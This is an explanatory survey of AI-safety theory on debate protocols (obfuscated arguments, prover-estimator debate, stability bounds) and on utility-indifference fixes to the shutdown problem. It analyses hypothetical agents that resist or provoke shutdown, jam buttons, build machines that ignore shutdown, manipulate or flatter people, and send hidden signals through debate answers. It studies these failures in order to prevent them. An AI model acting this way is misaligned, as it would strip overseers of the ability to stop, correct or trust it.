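Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps with one flaw, and the judge has time to check 20 steps chosen at random. The judge has a 2% chance of finding the flaw. Random checks work much better if the argument fails only when it has many flaws. With 100 flaws, the judge would find at least one about 88% of the time. Debate can therefore handle a long argument if a few mistakes wouldn't overturn its conclusion.

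An honest debater may also need a long argument in which every step matters. The dishonest opponent can then claim that it contains a mistake that is too hard to find. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument that one debater says is sound and the other says has a hidden flaw. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps, and the judge initially thinks it is equally likely to be sound or to have exactly one flawed step. If the judge checks 20 steps at random and finds no mistake, the probability that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to about 50.5%.

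A judge who accepts every argument that nobody can refute will accept obfuscated ones, but rejecting all such arguments would mean rejecting some honest ones too. The judge could also call a draw, but Barnes told Filan that this was just as worrying, because debates that keep ending in draws are useless for training.

Barnes and Christiano looked for other ways to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. An obfuscated argument doesn't reflect how the debater reached the answer, but honest experts may also have to replace an intuition with a long explanation that a layperson can follow. Obfuscated arguments are long and a single error can easily invalidate them, but the same was true of the honest physics arguments. Some of these had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to side with the honest debater.

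A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument looked suspicious. One of the researchers replied that experts may find an argument suspicious only because they have solved many similar problems, and that their suspicion is hard to justify to a judge.

### Factoring RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. In *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Ivezic (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher had factored a smaller number of this kind but that RSA-2048 was still out of reach for ordinary computers. In November 2026 there were rumours that an AI laboratory had broken 2048-bit RSA encryption, but Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic paper leaves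 RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) that the Anthropic paper people were worried about had nothing to do with RSA.

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest one uses a standard test to show that the number isn't prime, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest one picks a number X such that the smaller of the two factors seems equally likely to be on either side, then claims that there is no such factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. Someone who could always identify the false claim could halve the range in each round and find the factor after about 1,000 rounds, so reliably refuting the dishonest argument is as hard as factoring RSA-2048.

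The dishonest debater can also say that the honest proof has a mistake that is too hard to find. But Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a judge for long. A mistake in the proof should be much easier to find than a factor with about 300 digits, so failing to find a mistake is good evidence that the proof is right, while failing to find a factor is almost no evidence that there isn't one. The honest debater could explain this, and the judge could then reject arguments that rely on a famously hard problem. The physics arguments were more worrying because they consisted of ordinary claims about things like trains and icebergs, with no such obvious sign that something was wrong.

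### What the problem counts against

Cross-examination had made debate more powerful in theory. For debaters with unlimited computing power, it extended the 2018 result from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions have exponentially long proofs that a computer could check step by step. Nobody could read such a proof in full, but Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real debaters might know enough about its structure to lead a judge to any flaw.

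They concluded that this was too optimistic. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers in roughly the class MA, which have proofs short enough for a debater to write out and a checker, which may use random numbers, to verify in polynomial time. But if the debaters can write out the whole proof, a model trained to imitate human judges could check all of it, and there would be little need for an elaborate debate. Debate might still help people verify arguments too long for them to check unaided, but those arguments would have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

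Barnes and Christiano had no fix. Barnes told Filan that changing the rules wouldn't be enough and that the problem needed a completely different approach. Others have since designed protocols to avoid the problem, including the one in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026).

The theoretical part of this case is solid, and it wasn't new in 2020. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play may take more computation than the debaters have. Barnes and Christiano added the observation that people can often create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language, without the judge being able to tell. The evidence for that is much weaker. They believed they could do it for every physics question they were studying, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes told Filan that they hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" it and that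 other people shouldn't necessarily be convinced. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study with human debaters who could quote evidence, didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, though it recommended watching for them on harder questions.

The counterexample challenges the assumption that a debater with limited computing power can find the flaw in any false argument that an equally capable opponent can make. Without that assumption, the judge can't assume an unrefuted argument is true. The 2018 theorem still holds because it applies to debaters with unlimited computing power. The counterexample also doesn't show that people are bad at judging small, specific claims.

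It also doesn't refute another claim that debate depends on, that much of what a model knows can be supported by an argument, perhaps a very long one, whose steps people can follow. But a model may reach an answer quickly using concepts that people lack, and those concepts may not help it find a mistake in an argument written in human terms. This is similar to the ontology mismatch in ELK, except that here the honest debater would report the mistake but can't find it.

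Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. One was to identify a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, which would keep debate but narrow the claims made for it. The other was to find a way to trust what a model has learned from data without having it defend each conclusion in a debate.

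## Have later debate protocols removed the problem?

Since 2020, theorists have mostly followed the first of Barnes and Christiano's suggestions and restricted the arguments debaters may use. The simplest restriction, used in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), requires Alice to write out every step of her reasoning. Bob then names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

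### Writing out the whole argument

One of their examples is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice finds the studies, leaves out the badly flawed ones, runs the statistics and gives her reasons at each step. Whether a study is badly flawed is a matter of judgment, so she also estimates what fraction of people would agree with her, say three quarters. If Bob disputes that step, human raters answer only that question, and Alice wins if the fraction who agree is close enough to her estimate.

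For an argument with T steps, the honest debater needs computing time that grows only slightly faster than T, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with T. This holds even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. When people's judgments are uncertain and a small change in them could change the probability of the conclusion by K times as much, the number of ratings the judge needs grows as K². Checking a conclusion that depends delicately on many uncertain judgments therefore takes many ratings.

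Obfuscation fails here because every step is written out and small enough for Bob to check. But the honest debater must be able to produce an argument that people could check in full if they had the time. As Barnes and Christiano had pointed out, a model that imitates the judge could then do the checking without a debate, so the protocol mainly saves human labour. It also gives up an attractive feature of the original idea, that debaters could split a huge claim and follow only one branch. Once Alice may assert a sub-claim without writing out its support, Bob may again know that one of her sub-claims is false but not which one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether any protocol could allow such splitting and still keep honest debating computationally feasible.

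### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues brought splitting back but gave Bob a different job. He no longer has to pick out the false sub-claim. He only has to say how likely each one is to be true. A round of *prover-estimator debate* goes like this:

1. Alice, the prover, says whether Bob's earlier estimate for the current claim was too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
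2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each sub-claim, which can depend on the answers to the sub-claims before it.
3. The protocol uses Bob's probabilities to draw a random answer to each sub-claim, then works out whether the current claim would be true given those answers.
4. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

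Let p be Bob's earlier estimate for the current claim, and let m be 1 if the drawn answers make the claim true and 0 if they don't. Alice's prediction a is +1 if she said p was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she said it was about right. She receives

stake × a × (m − p),

and Bob loses the same amount. Suppose Bob gave a claim 70%, but his probabilities for the sub-claims make it true only 40% of the time. If Alice said that 70% was too high, she gains 0.3 of the stake on average. In the last round, the person's verdict takes the place of m. Alice also gets a small opening payment if a random draw from Bob's first estimate matches her answer to the whole question. So Alice earns money by predicting which way Bob is wrong, and Bob protects himself by giving estimates whose errors she can't predict.

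In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare an obfuscated argument to a program whose bugs neither the reviewer nor the programmer can locate. Under the old rules, the programmer would win this debate. The new protocol changes that. In the false argument with 1,000 steps and one flaw that neither debater can find, Bob gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true. If he treated the steps as independent, his estimates would imply a 37% chance that all of them are true, and Alice could point out that this conflicts with his view that the conclusion is false. But he can say that if the first 999 steps are true, the last one must be false, which makes his estimates fully consistent.

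Alice still has to choose a step and bet on it. If she says that 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.001 of the stake 99.9% of the time and loses 0.999 of it 0.1% of the time, so on average she gains nothing. She could do better only if she had some idea where the flaw was, and then Bob, who has similar abilities, should have some idea too.

The general proof fixes Alice's strategy and has Bob start by assigning equal probability to every combination of answers. It then repeatedly finds an error in Bob's probabilities that Alice could exploit and corrects it. After a limited number of corrections, Alice can't distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth, on average over the questions. The proof measures Bob's effort relative to Alice's. Bob is a circuit that can consult a copy of Alice at every step, and the circuit's size doesn't depend on how hard her sub-claims are to settle.

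However, the size depends heavily on how many sub-claims she makes at once. With q sub-claims per round, the bound contains a factor of at least 2^(2q), which is about a million when q is 10. Nobody can run the correcting procedure, because it needs the true answers. The proof therefore shows that a good Bob of limited size exists, but not that training would find him. Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* describes the first end-to-end attempt to train language models with this protocol.

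### Stable and unstable arguments

Bob can use the same trick against an honest argument with 1,000 steps. He claims that exactly one step is false and gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true. Alice knows that they are all true, but she gains only 0.001 of the stake by saying so. She needs an argument where Bob must be clearly wrong about at least one sub-claim if he denies the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whatever probabilities Bob gives,

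error on the conclusion ≤ ρ × largest error on any sub-claim.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a 2026 paper, illustrates this with a claim that is true if most of the papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and 66 of them support the claim. To deny it, Bob has to maintain that at least 17 of the 66 don't. Even if he spreads his doubt evenly, he can give each of the 66 only about a 74% chance of supporting the claim, so Alice can pick any of them and win about a quarter of the stake. If only 50 papers support the claim, Bob needs to doubt just one, so he can give each of the 50 a 98% chance.

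| Argument | False sub-claims needed to overturn it | ρ | ρ³ (three levels of splitting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 66 of 99 papers in favour | 17 | about 4 | about 60 |
| Majority vote, 50 of 99 papers in favour | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| 99 steps that must all be right | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

The main theorem compares what Alice can earn by being honest with what she can earn otherwise. Suppose that, for nearly all questions, she knows the right answer to every sub-claim she uses and has a ρ-stable argument with d levels of splitting. Then, whatever Bob does, honesty earns her an expected payoff of at least

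1/ρ^(d+1).

For any strategy of Alice's, honest or not, there is a Bob of limited size who keeps her expected payoff to at most

(probability that her answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here η is a small error that Bob can reduce by computing more, and the computation required grows as 1/η². So if Alice has stable arguments, she does best by answering almost every question correctly. But with ρ = 4 and three levels, her reward for honesty is only 1/256, and being wrong about a tenth of the questions lowers it by only about 0.0004. Bob has to make η smaller than that before the difference is detectable in training.

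The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round to stop Bob from reducing his penalty for a lie by spreading it across sub-claims. If he is wrong by 40 percentage points about the conclusion and ρ is 4, he must be wrong by at least 10 points about some sub-claim. Since the stakes are four times as high in the next round, he loses as much for those 10 points as for the original 40.

Only the first half of the theorem needs a stable argument. If Alice knows the right answer and has only an unstable argument for it, the protocol may fail to reward her, but it doesn't reward her for a false answer either. The developer can also see from her low reward that training hasn't worked.

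One way to make arguments stable is to support each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. The protocol can't check that the evidence is independent, so with this technique, safety depends on an assumption that someone has to establish in another way. If ten papers all rely on the same faulty data set, they amount to only one piece of evidence, and a majority vote among them could make a false claim look well supported.

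The definition and payoffs above come from a July 2026 revision, which corrected an error in the first preprint's main theorem. The original definition required ρ to be less than 1, so that errors shrank at every step towards the conclusion. That requirement was much stronger than the revised one, since even the majority vote with 66 papers in favour has a ρ of about 4.

### A simpler protocol and a lower bound

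The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* works for the same stable problems but is easier to follow. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob calculates ρ from the structure of her argument, and if ρ is above an agreed limit, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. A person judges the last sub-claim.

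Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support her claim, but the claim is false. At least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so a random pick finds one of them about a quarter of the time. With three levels of this kind, a single debate has at least about a 1 in 60 chance of catching her, and 300 debates catch her more than 99% of the time. Checking everything would take almost a million judgments.

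This protocol gives a stronger guarantee than the 2025 theorem in two ways. Its guarantee holds for each question separately, not only on average over many questions. Honesty is also a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it is best for each debater whatever the other does. The 2025 result uses a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob adapts to it. Such an equilibrium is generally harder to reach in training.

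Bob doesn't need to be as capable as Alice either. When a reader asked in 2025 what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied in the comments on his and Brown-Cohen's post that the proof assumes both debaters have similar knowledge and methods. He added that a stronger Alice could make arguments Bob couldn't defend against. In the new protocol, Bob only has to understand the structure of her argument well enough to choose sub-claims with the right probabilities.

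But the 2026 protocol is far from the original debate proposal. In 2018, Irving and colleagues hoped that a skilled opponent would find the one flaw a judge would miss. The 2026 protocol relies on random spot checks instead of that skill. These checks work when an argument has many flaws, so the protocol bans arguments in which a single flaw would matter.

The paper also proves that no other protocol can do much better under the same conditions. If every split in the best available argument for a question has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any reliable protocol needs roughly ρ^d judgments for that question, including those Bob makes himself by predicting what a person would say. This holds even if Bob is honest and the judge can see the whole argument in advance. The paper's protocol is therefore *instance-optimal*, meaning that it is about as efficient as possible on each question, not just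 on the hardest ones. If a claim rests on 99 steps that must all be right, each of those rests on 99 more, and each of those on another 99, any reliable protocol has to check a large share of the 970,299 final steps.

This result covers all protocols that treat human judgment as a black box, which answers questions without revealing how it reaches its answers. Like the barriers for P versus NP, it also applies to methods nobody has thought of yet.

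### Why debate theorems treat people as a black box

Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s that a single untrusted prover, with no opponent, can convince a weak checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The proof rewrites the problem as a polynomial and asks for its value at randomly chosen points, most of which don't correspond to any ordinary yes-or-no question. This works for a program whose code we can read, but not for a person. A person can tell us whether a study is badly flawed, but can't evaluate that judgment at a point such as 17. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the theorem is false for computations that consult a black box.

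*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute therefore hold that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. The 2018 debate theorem relativizes because it holds whatever is inside the black box, and this is one of the main theoretical reasons for having a second debater.

Chen and colleagues would prefer to do without a second AI system, because debate needs two of equal ability, at least one of them truthful, and they object that this may not be realistic. Their objection is much weaker against the newest protocol, where Bob mostly has to sample. But their alternative helps show where the difficulty lies. They cite a proof that no single-prover method can handle every computation that consults a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the black box being right, the checker has to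 check them all. They then construct single-prover proofs for computations whose result doesn't change when a small fraction ε of the answers are wrong.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* shows that such computations have a ρ of at most about 1/ε. The two frameworks differ in other ways, since Chen and colleagues assume everyone knows the full computation in advance, but one-prover and two-prover methods both have difficulty with the same kind of argument. This suggests that the limit comes from checking black-box judgments and that changing the rules of debate won't remove it.

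Learning more about how people judge might offer a way past the limit, though the 2026 paper calls it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment. The paper also raises the possibility that Bob could somehow use his ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Chen and colleagues need only one query when the black box has a simple algebraic structure, which a designer can build into a database but not into a person.

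### Do real questions have stable arguments?

None of these theorems establishes how many important questions have stable arguments, as Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge about theirs. There is some reason to expect stable arguments on questions that depend on messy evidence. Scientists who combine many studies often drop one at a time to see whether the conclusion changes, and a conclusion that depends on a single fallible judgment deserves little trust anyway. Proofs lack this stability because one wrong step invalidates them, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give mathematical sub-claims to a proof checker and debate only the rest.

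In a comment on the 2025 post, Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions. Irving agreed. Barnes later added that she didn't think the protocol solved the examples in the original post. If a mistake in any step of the honest 30-step physics arguments would have overturned the conclusion, their ρ was about 30.

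Jacob Pfau, who worked on the debate safety case, asked whether Barnes was unimpressed because she already knew that obfuscation threatened only debate's usefulness. She replied that she had always seen it that way. The original problem was to recognise the honest arguments among those that might be obfuscated, and an honest argument that is long and fragile still gets no credit. Barnes would like a protocol that trusts a long argument when it can tell that the debaters would easily find any flaw, as they would in a proof that RSA-2048 isn't prime.

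There is little evidence that such cases are common or that they are rare. Barnes mentions a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing any paired texts. It may translate a sentence correctly but have no compact, stable argument to convince someone who doesn't speak the language. But she also thinks such cases may be rare, and that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have found more stable arguments if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

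### What the safety case still assumes

Buhl and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote their safety case with prover-estimator debate in mind. It covers an AI system that does research in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and that developers keep training through debate during use. The developer must show that training has reached the equilibrium of the debate game, that answers at equilibrium are mostly right, that the system stays that way in use, and that its remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

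The new protocols help mainly with the second of these claims, and even there they need stability. Buhl and colleagues didn't know how to support that assumption and left the space for evidence blank. They would also have to show that the model isn't avoiding certain winning moves during training to keep them from being reinforced, and they didn't yet know how. Human judges must also be free of large systematic errors. If people always find cheerful claims more plausible, for example, even a complete check of every branch could give the wrong answer. Buhl and colleagues didn't think anyone could yet make a strong case for safety on this basis, but they hoped better techniques would change that.

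Prover-estimator debate also reopens a problem that Barnes and Christiano had fixed. It has no cross-examination, so a debater could again change what a word means from one sub-claim to the next. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and their institute, UK AISI, lists bringing back counterarguments and cross-examination as an open problem, along with reducing how much computing Bob has to do.

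Even if a protocol always produced the right verdict, a debater with a hidden aim could still influence what else the judge comes to believe. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many different sets of true claims can support the same conclusion. The debater can choose which claims to present, and how to frame and order them.

Holland and colleagues' worked example uses the 2023 protocol, in which Alice reports a probability at each step and the judge tolerates small errors. She can shift each number slightly to signal something unrelated to the question. Each shift reveals very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and she still wins the debate. They suggest checking for errors that persist over many rounds, which makes such signals harder to send but gives the judge more work. The signals don't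 bring back the problem of obfuscated arguments, since the verdict is still right. They matter for the safety case because an AI doing research could use true but selective reports to push a company in a direction the AI chooses.

### Defeated or confined?

In theory, the later protocols prevent a false answer from winning through an obfuscated argument. In prover-estimator debate, Alice gains nothing from a flaw that neither side can find, and under the 2026 rules she loses immediately if her argument is too fragile. Both results still depend on human judgments being right where it matters, and on training producing the strategies in the proofs.

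An honest debater still faces the problem, but only with unstable arguments. Given the lower bound, a new set of rules is unlikely to solve it for those arguments, at least while human judgment remains a black box.

Nobody has shown that a debater can find the flaw in any false argument an equally capable opponent can make, which is the assumption Barnes and Christiano challenged. The new protocols work because they no longer rely on this assumption. They rely instead on honest answers having stable arguments, and the evidence for that is still missing.

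## Why did the utility-indifference fixes to the shutdown problem fail?

ELK and debate are about getting true answers from an AI system, while the shutdown problem is about whether people can stop an agent that acts in the world when they think something has gone wrong. Maximising expected utility is enough to make an agent resist being stopped, even if it has no wish to survive.

Suppose an agent runs a factory. Its utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. If nobody presses its shutdown button, the outcome is worth 100. If somebody does, the agent shuts down and the outcome is worth 20. With a 30% chance of a press, leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76. Jamming the button would take time away from its work but guarantee an outcome worth 95, so the agent jams it.

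If the programmers raise the reward for shutting down to 150, the agent expects 115 if it leaves the button alone and 150 if it presses the button, so it presses it. If it can't reach the button, it may do something harmful to alarm people into pressing it. Soares and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If an agent can give up some reward to make a press less likely, a low enough shutdown reward makes that worthwhile, and a high enough one makes it worthwhile to cause a press.

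A reward of exactly 100 would remove both incentives, but only until the value of the factory's work changes. The agent would again have a reason to jam the button if a large order doubled that value, or to press the button if a fire destroyed half the stock.

Programmers could instead penalise the agent for interfering. Soares and colleagues thought the agent would then look for ways to influence people that the penalty's definition didn't cover. They compared the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They wanted an agent with no reason to interfere.

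### Five requirements

In their model, the agent acts once, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. The programmers have written two utility functions. U_N describes the agent's normal work and may contain mistakes, which is why people need the button. U_S rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function U that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
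2. It has no reason to prevent a press.
3. It has no reason to press the button or get someone else to press it.
4. It has a reason to build other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

Soares and colleagues took U_S as given, although they thought it would be hard to write. An agent that is halfway through constructing a building might endanger people by stopping immediately. If it has to take the building apart first, parts of the agent may need to keep running for days.

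Researchers still use this list. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) evaluates a new kind of goal against it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) drops the third requirement, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to shut it down.

### The correction term

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI system wired to explosives, with a person holding the detonator. A system that planned to turn against people would normally have to seize the explosives or stop the person first. If it valued being blown up as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to do either, and the person could still destroy it. Armstrong's formula made the system indifferent to a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that would almost certainly set off the explosives.

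Soares and colleagues applied a variation of this to the button. If a is the agent's first action, then

U = U_N if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does,

where the correction term is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

E[U_N | no press; a] is the value the agent expects from its normal work if it takes action a and nobody presses the button. The correction adds this amount to the agent's utility and subtracts the value it expects from shutting down, so the agent's expected value is the same whether or not anyone presses the button.

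In the factory, an agent that leaves the button alone receives a correction of 100 − 20 = 80, which makes the pressed branch worth 100, the same as the unpressed one. If the agent jams the button, its work is worth only 95, and the correction makes the pressed branch worth 95 too. The agent therefore loses 5 by jamming the button, however likely a press was. If shutting down is worth 150 instead of 20, the correction becomes −50, and the agent has no reason to cause a press either.

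The agent also shuts down after someone presses the button. The correction depends only on the agent's first action, so after the press the agent can't change the correction and can gain only by doing what U_S rewards. Before the press, it acts exactly like an agent that maximises U_N and is certain that nobody will press the button.

Corrections like this can be useful for other purposes. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Because it earns rewards for serving drinks, it gives wristbands to everybody, including children. A correction between the two jobs cancels any later gain from extra wristbands, so the robot gives them only to people who look old enough and still serves drinks properly afterwards.

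### Managing the news

The proof that the agent won't sacrifice value to influence the button applies only to actions that lower the value of the outcome where the button isn't pressed. Soares and colleagues found a way for the agent to raise that value.

Suppose someone is about to toss a coin. If nobody presses the shutdown button, heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails is worth 0. If the agent doesn't interfere and button presses are independent of the coin, its expected utility when the button isn't pressed is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The correction makes its expected utility when the button is pressed 5 as well.

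Now suppose the agent builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button then means the coin landed heads, so the unpressed branch is worth 10, and the correction raises the pressed branch's value to 10 too. The agent would give up as much as 5 units of utility to build the arm.

| When does a press happen? | Unpressed branch | Pressed branch after correction | Agent's expected utility |
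|---|---|---|---|
| Regardless of the coin | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only on tails | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only on heads | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arm has no effect on the coin, which still lands tails half the time. When the coin lands tails, the agent shuts down and receives a correction as if the coin had landed heads. Soares and colleagues compared this to "managing the news", a phrase the philosopher David Lewis used to criticise a theory of rational choice that treats an action as good if learning that one had taken it would be good news.

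This problem gets worse when good outcomes are rarer. An agent with a lottery ticket can arrange for the shutdown button to be pressed if the ticket loses, and then value the ticket as a certain win, so it will take wild gambles. If it can't reach the button, it may commit to doing damage whenever it loses, so that people press the button.

The last row of the table is also worrying. People may plan to press the button when the agent gets news it considers very good, because it judges news by the untrusted U_N. The agent would then gain by stopping them or changing their minds.

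Armstrong's 2010 formula avoided this trick by comparing only worlds with the same history up to the random event. If the agent had already lost the lottery, it had lost in all the worlds being compared. But people press a button in response to what they see, so whether they press it can depend on coins and lotteries, unlike the result of a quantum measurement.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes two other attempts that failed because of the same trick. One always gave a press of the shutdown button a weight of 25%, whatever its real probability. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. An agent with this rule could commit to pressing the button only if the asteroid hits, and would then act as if this lowered the chance of a hit to 25%.

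The other attempt, a simplified form of a proposal by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, was to look for an action that is still best once the agent accounts for how likely that action makes a button press. In the asteroid example, the search can keep switching between two actions. If the agent commits to pressing the button on a hit, a press becomes 99% likely. At that probability, pressing on a miss looks better, but committing to that makes a press only 1% likely, and then pressing on a hit looks better again.

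### The causal version

In all these cases, the agent treats the state of the button as evidence about the coin or the asteroid. Olah and Taylor's full proposal removes that connection. The agent instead estimates what its work would be worth if something outside its control kept the button up, rather than what its work is worth given that nobody pressed the button. In the notation of causal models, E[U_N | do(no press)] replaces E[U_N | no press].

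Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference*, shows how this could work with a hidden three-sided die. With a tiny probability, the die triggers a mechanism that keeps the button up even if someone pushes it. With the same tiny probability, it triggers one that forces the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent's utility is

U = q × [held up] × U_N + (1 − q) × [forced down] × U_S,

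where each bracket is 1 if that mechanism operates and 0 if it doesn't, and q is the weight on normal work. The agent therefore ignores every world in which the button works normally. In the worlds it does care about, the die has already decided the button's position, so the agent gains nothing by pushing or guarding it.

The arm is now useless too. When the die holds the button up, the coin still lands tails half the time, so the agent's work is worth 5 with or without the arm. If building the arm lowers the agent's utility even slightly, the agent won't build it.

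With equal weights, the agent divides its effort between two possible futures until it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. Taylor points out that it will gather resources and delay important decisions until then, because it doesn't yet know which goal it will pursue.

### Machines that ignore the button

The causal version also repairs a failure that Soares and colleagues considered harder to fix. They imagined an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for the project's heavy machinery. Suppose making the machines stop when someone presses the button lowers the value of the agent's work from 100 to 99. If someone presses the button and the machines ignore it, the result is worth −1,000 under U_S.

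| Software | U_N if nobody presses | U_S if somebody presses | Plain indifference | Causal version with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |
| Obeys the button | 99 | 0 | 99 | 49.5 |

Under plain indifference, the agent chooses the software that ignores the button. The −1,000 doesn't deter it, because the correction rises to 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 and cancels the loss. The agent would make the same choice however small the gain and however great the damage. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* gives the example of an AI system that coordinates drones and won't give up anything to make sure they land safely, rather than fall out of the sky, when someone shuts it down.

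The same problem arises if the agent can rewrite its own code. Deleting its shutdown function leads to disaster if the shutdown button is pressed, but the disaster also raises the correction. Arbital traces this to the minus sign in front of U_S and warns against ever putting a minus sign in front of a utility function.

The correction may not last either. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledged that in their scheme for switching between jobs, an agent could delete the correction without gaining or losing any expected reward. To make the correction more stable, they suggested cancelling slightly less than the full value of the second job. For a shutdown button, that would give the agent a small reason to prepare for a press, but usually also a small reason to influence the button, because the two branches would no longer be exactly equal.

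The causal version has no correction term, so the agent counts the damage from runaway machines in full. With equal weights, it gives up 1 unit of utility to avoid losing 1,000. According to Soares and colleagues, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) already contained a version that avoided the successor problem, but it made agents act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. The causal version has a similar weakness.

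### What indifference guarantees

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, worked out conditions under which each version is safe. They look for three properties:

- *Obedience* means that the agent, along with anything it has built, shuts down when a person asks.
- *Vigilance* means that the person asks whenever the information they have favours shutting down.
- *Caution* means that shutting the agent down would do no harm on balance.

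They prove that an agent with all three properties is, on average, at least as good for the person as a neutral outcome.

Plain indifference can provide a weaker form of obedience that covers only requests people might make given how the agent behaves. Even this requires strong conditions. Every first action the agent might prefer must leave people vigilant and the agent able to obey. People must always have some chance of giving either instruction, and shutting down must never do harm. The requirement that the agent can still obey assumes that it hasn't built machines that ignore the button.

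In the causal version, the agent will choose to stay obedient if *some* way of doing so exists and the penalty for disobeying is large enough. This is an improvement, because it gives the agent a reason to keep itself and its machines able to shut down. But both results assume that the agent's preferred plan leaves people vigilant, and neither formula ensures that it does.

### What the causal version doesn't repair

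Carey and Everitt's main example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Suppose that flattery makes conversations longer and also makes users less likely to switch the chatbot off when they should. An indifferent chatbot has no reason to flatter people to avoid being switched off, but it will still flatter them to prolong the conversation. It will also obey a request to shut down, but users may not make that request because of the flattery.

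Carey and Everitt analyze a small model of this kind. A person is equally likely to want the agent to stop or to continue, and asks for what they want unless the agent manipulates them. The agent's normal task slightly rewards manipulation. Plain and causal indifference both lead the agent to manipulate the person and then do whatever they ask. The person's average utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down.

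The causal version also only partly solves the problem of keeping the button working. In Taylor's setup, the agent has a reason to repair a broken wire between the button and itself, because it needs to know when the die has forced the button down. But it has no reason to unlock the room where people would go to press the button, because in the worlds it cares about, their pressing it makes no difference.

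Taylor's post describes two more failures, both caused by the agent ignoring nearly all the worlds that could really happen. One is that the agent makes bad bets. The die decides the button's position in every world the agent cares about, so the agent treats that position as unrelated to whether anyone is pushing the button. If money were equally useful to both its goals and the goals had equal weights, the agent would bet at slightly better than even odds that the button would stay up, even while someone was leaning on it, and would almost always lose.

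The other failure is more dangerous. Suppose people push the button but it doesn't go down, so they try to destroy the agent with bombs. The agent cares about its normal work exactly in the worlds where the button stays up whatever people do, so it has a reason to prevent the bombing, perhaps by manipulating people beforehand. People could promise not to use bombs if the button fails, but Taylor considers this brittle and unrealistic.

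The step that stops the agent from managing the news also causes this failure. Under plain indifference, an unpressed button is evidence that people didn't try to press it, so the agent has little reason to plan for a fight. The causal version discards that evidence along with the misleading evidence about the coin. Taylor wanted a solution that didn't rely on a causal counterfactual but was unsure whether such a solution exists.

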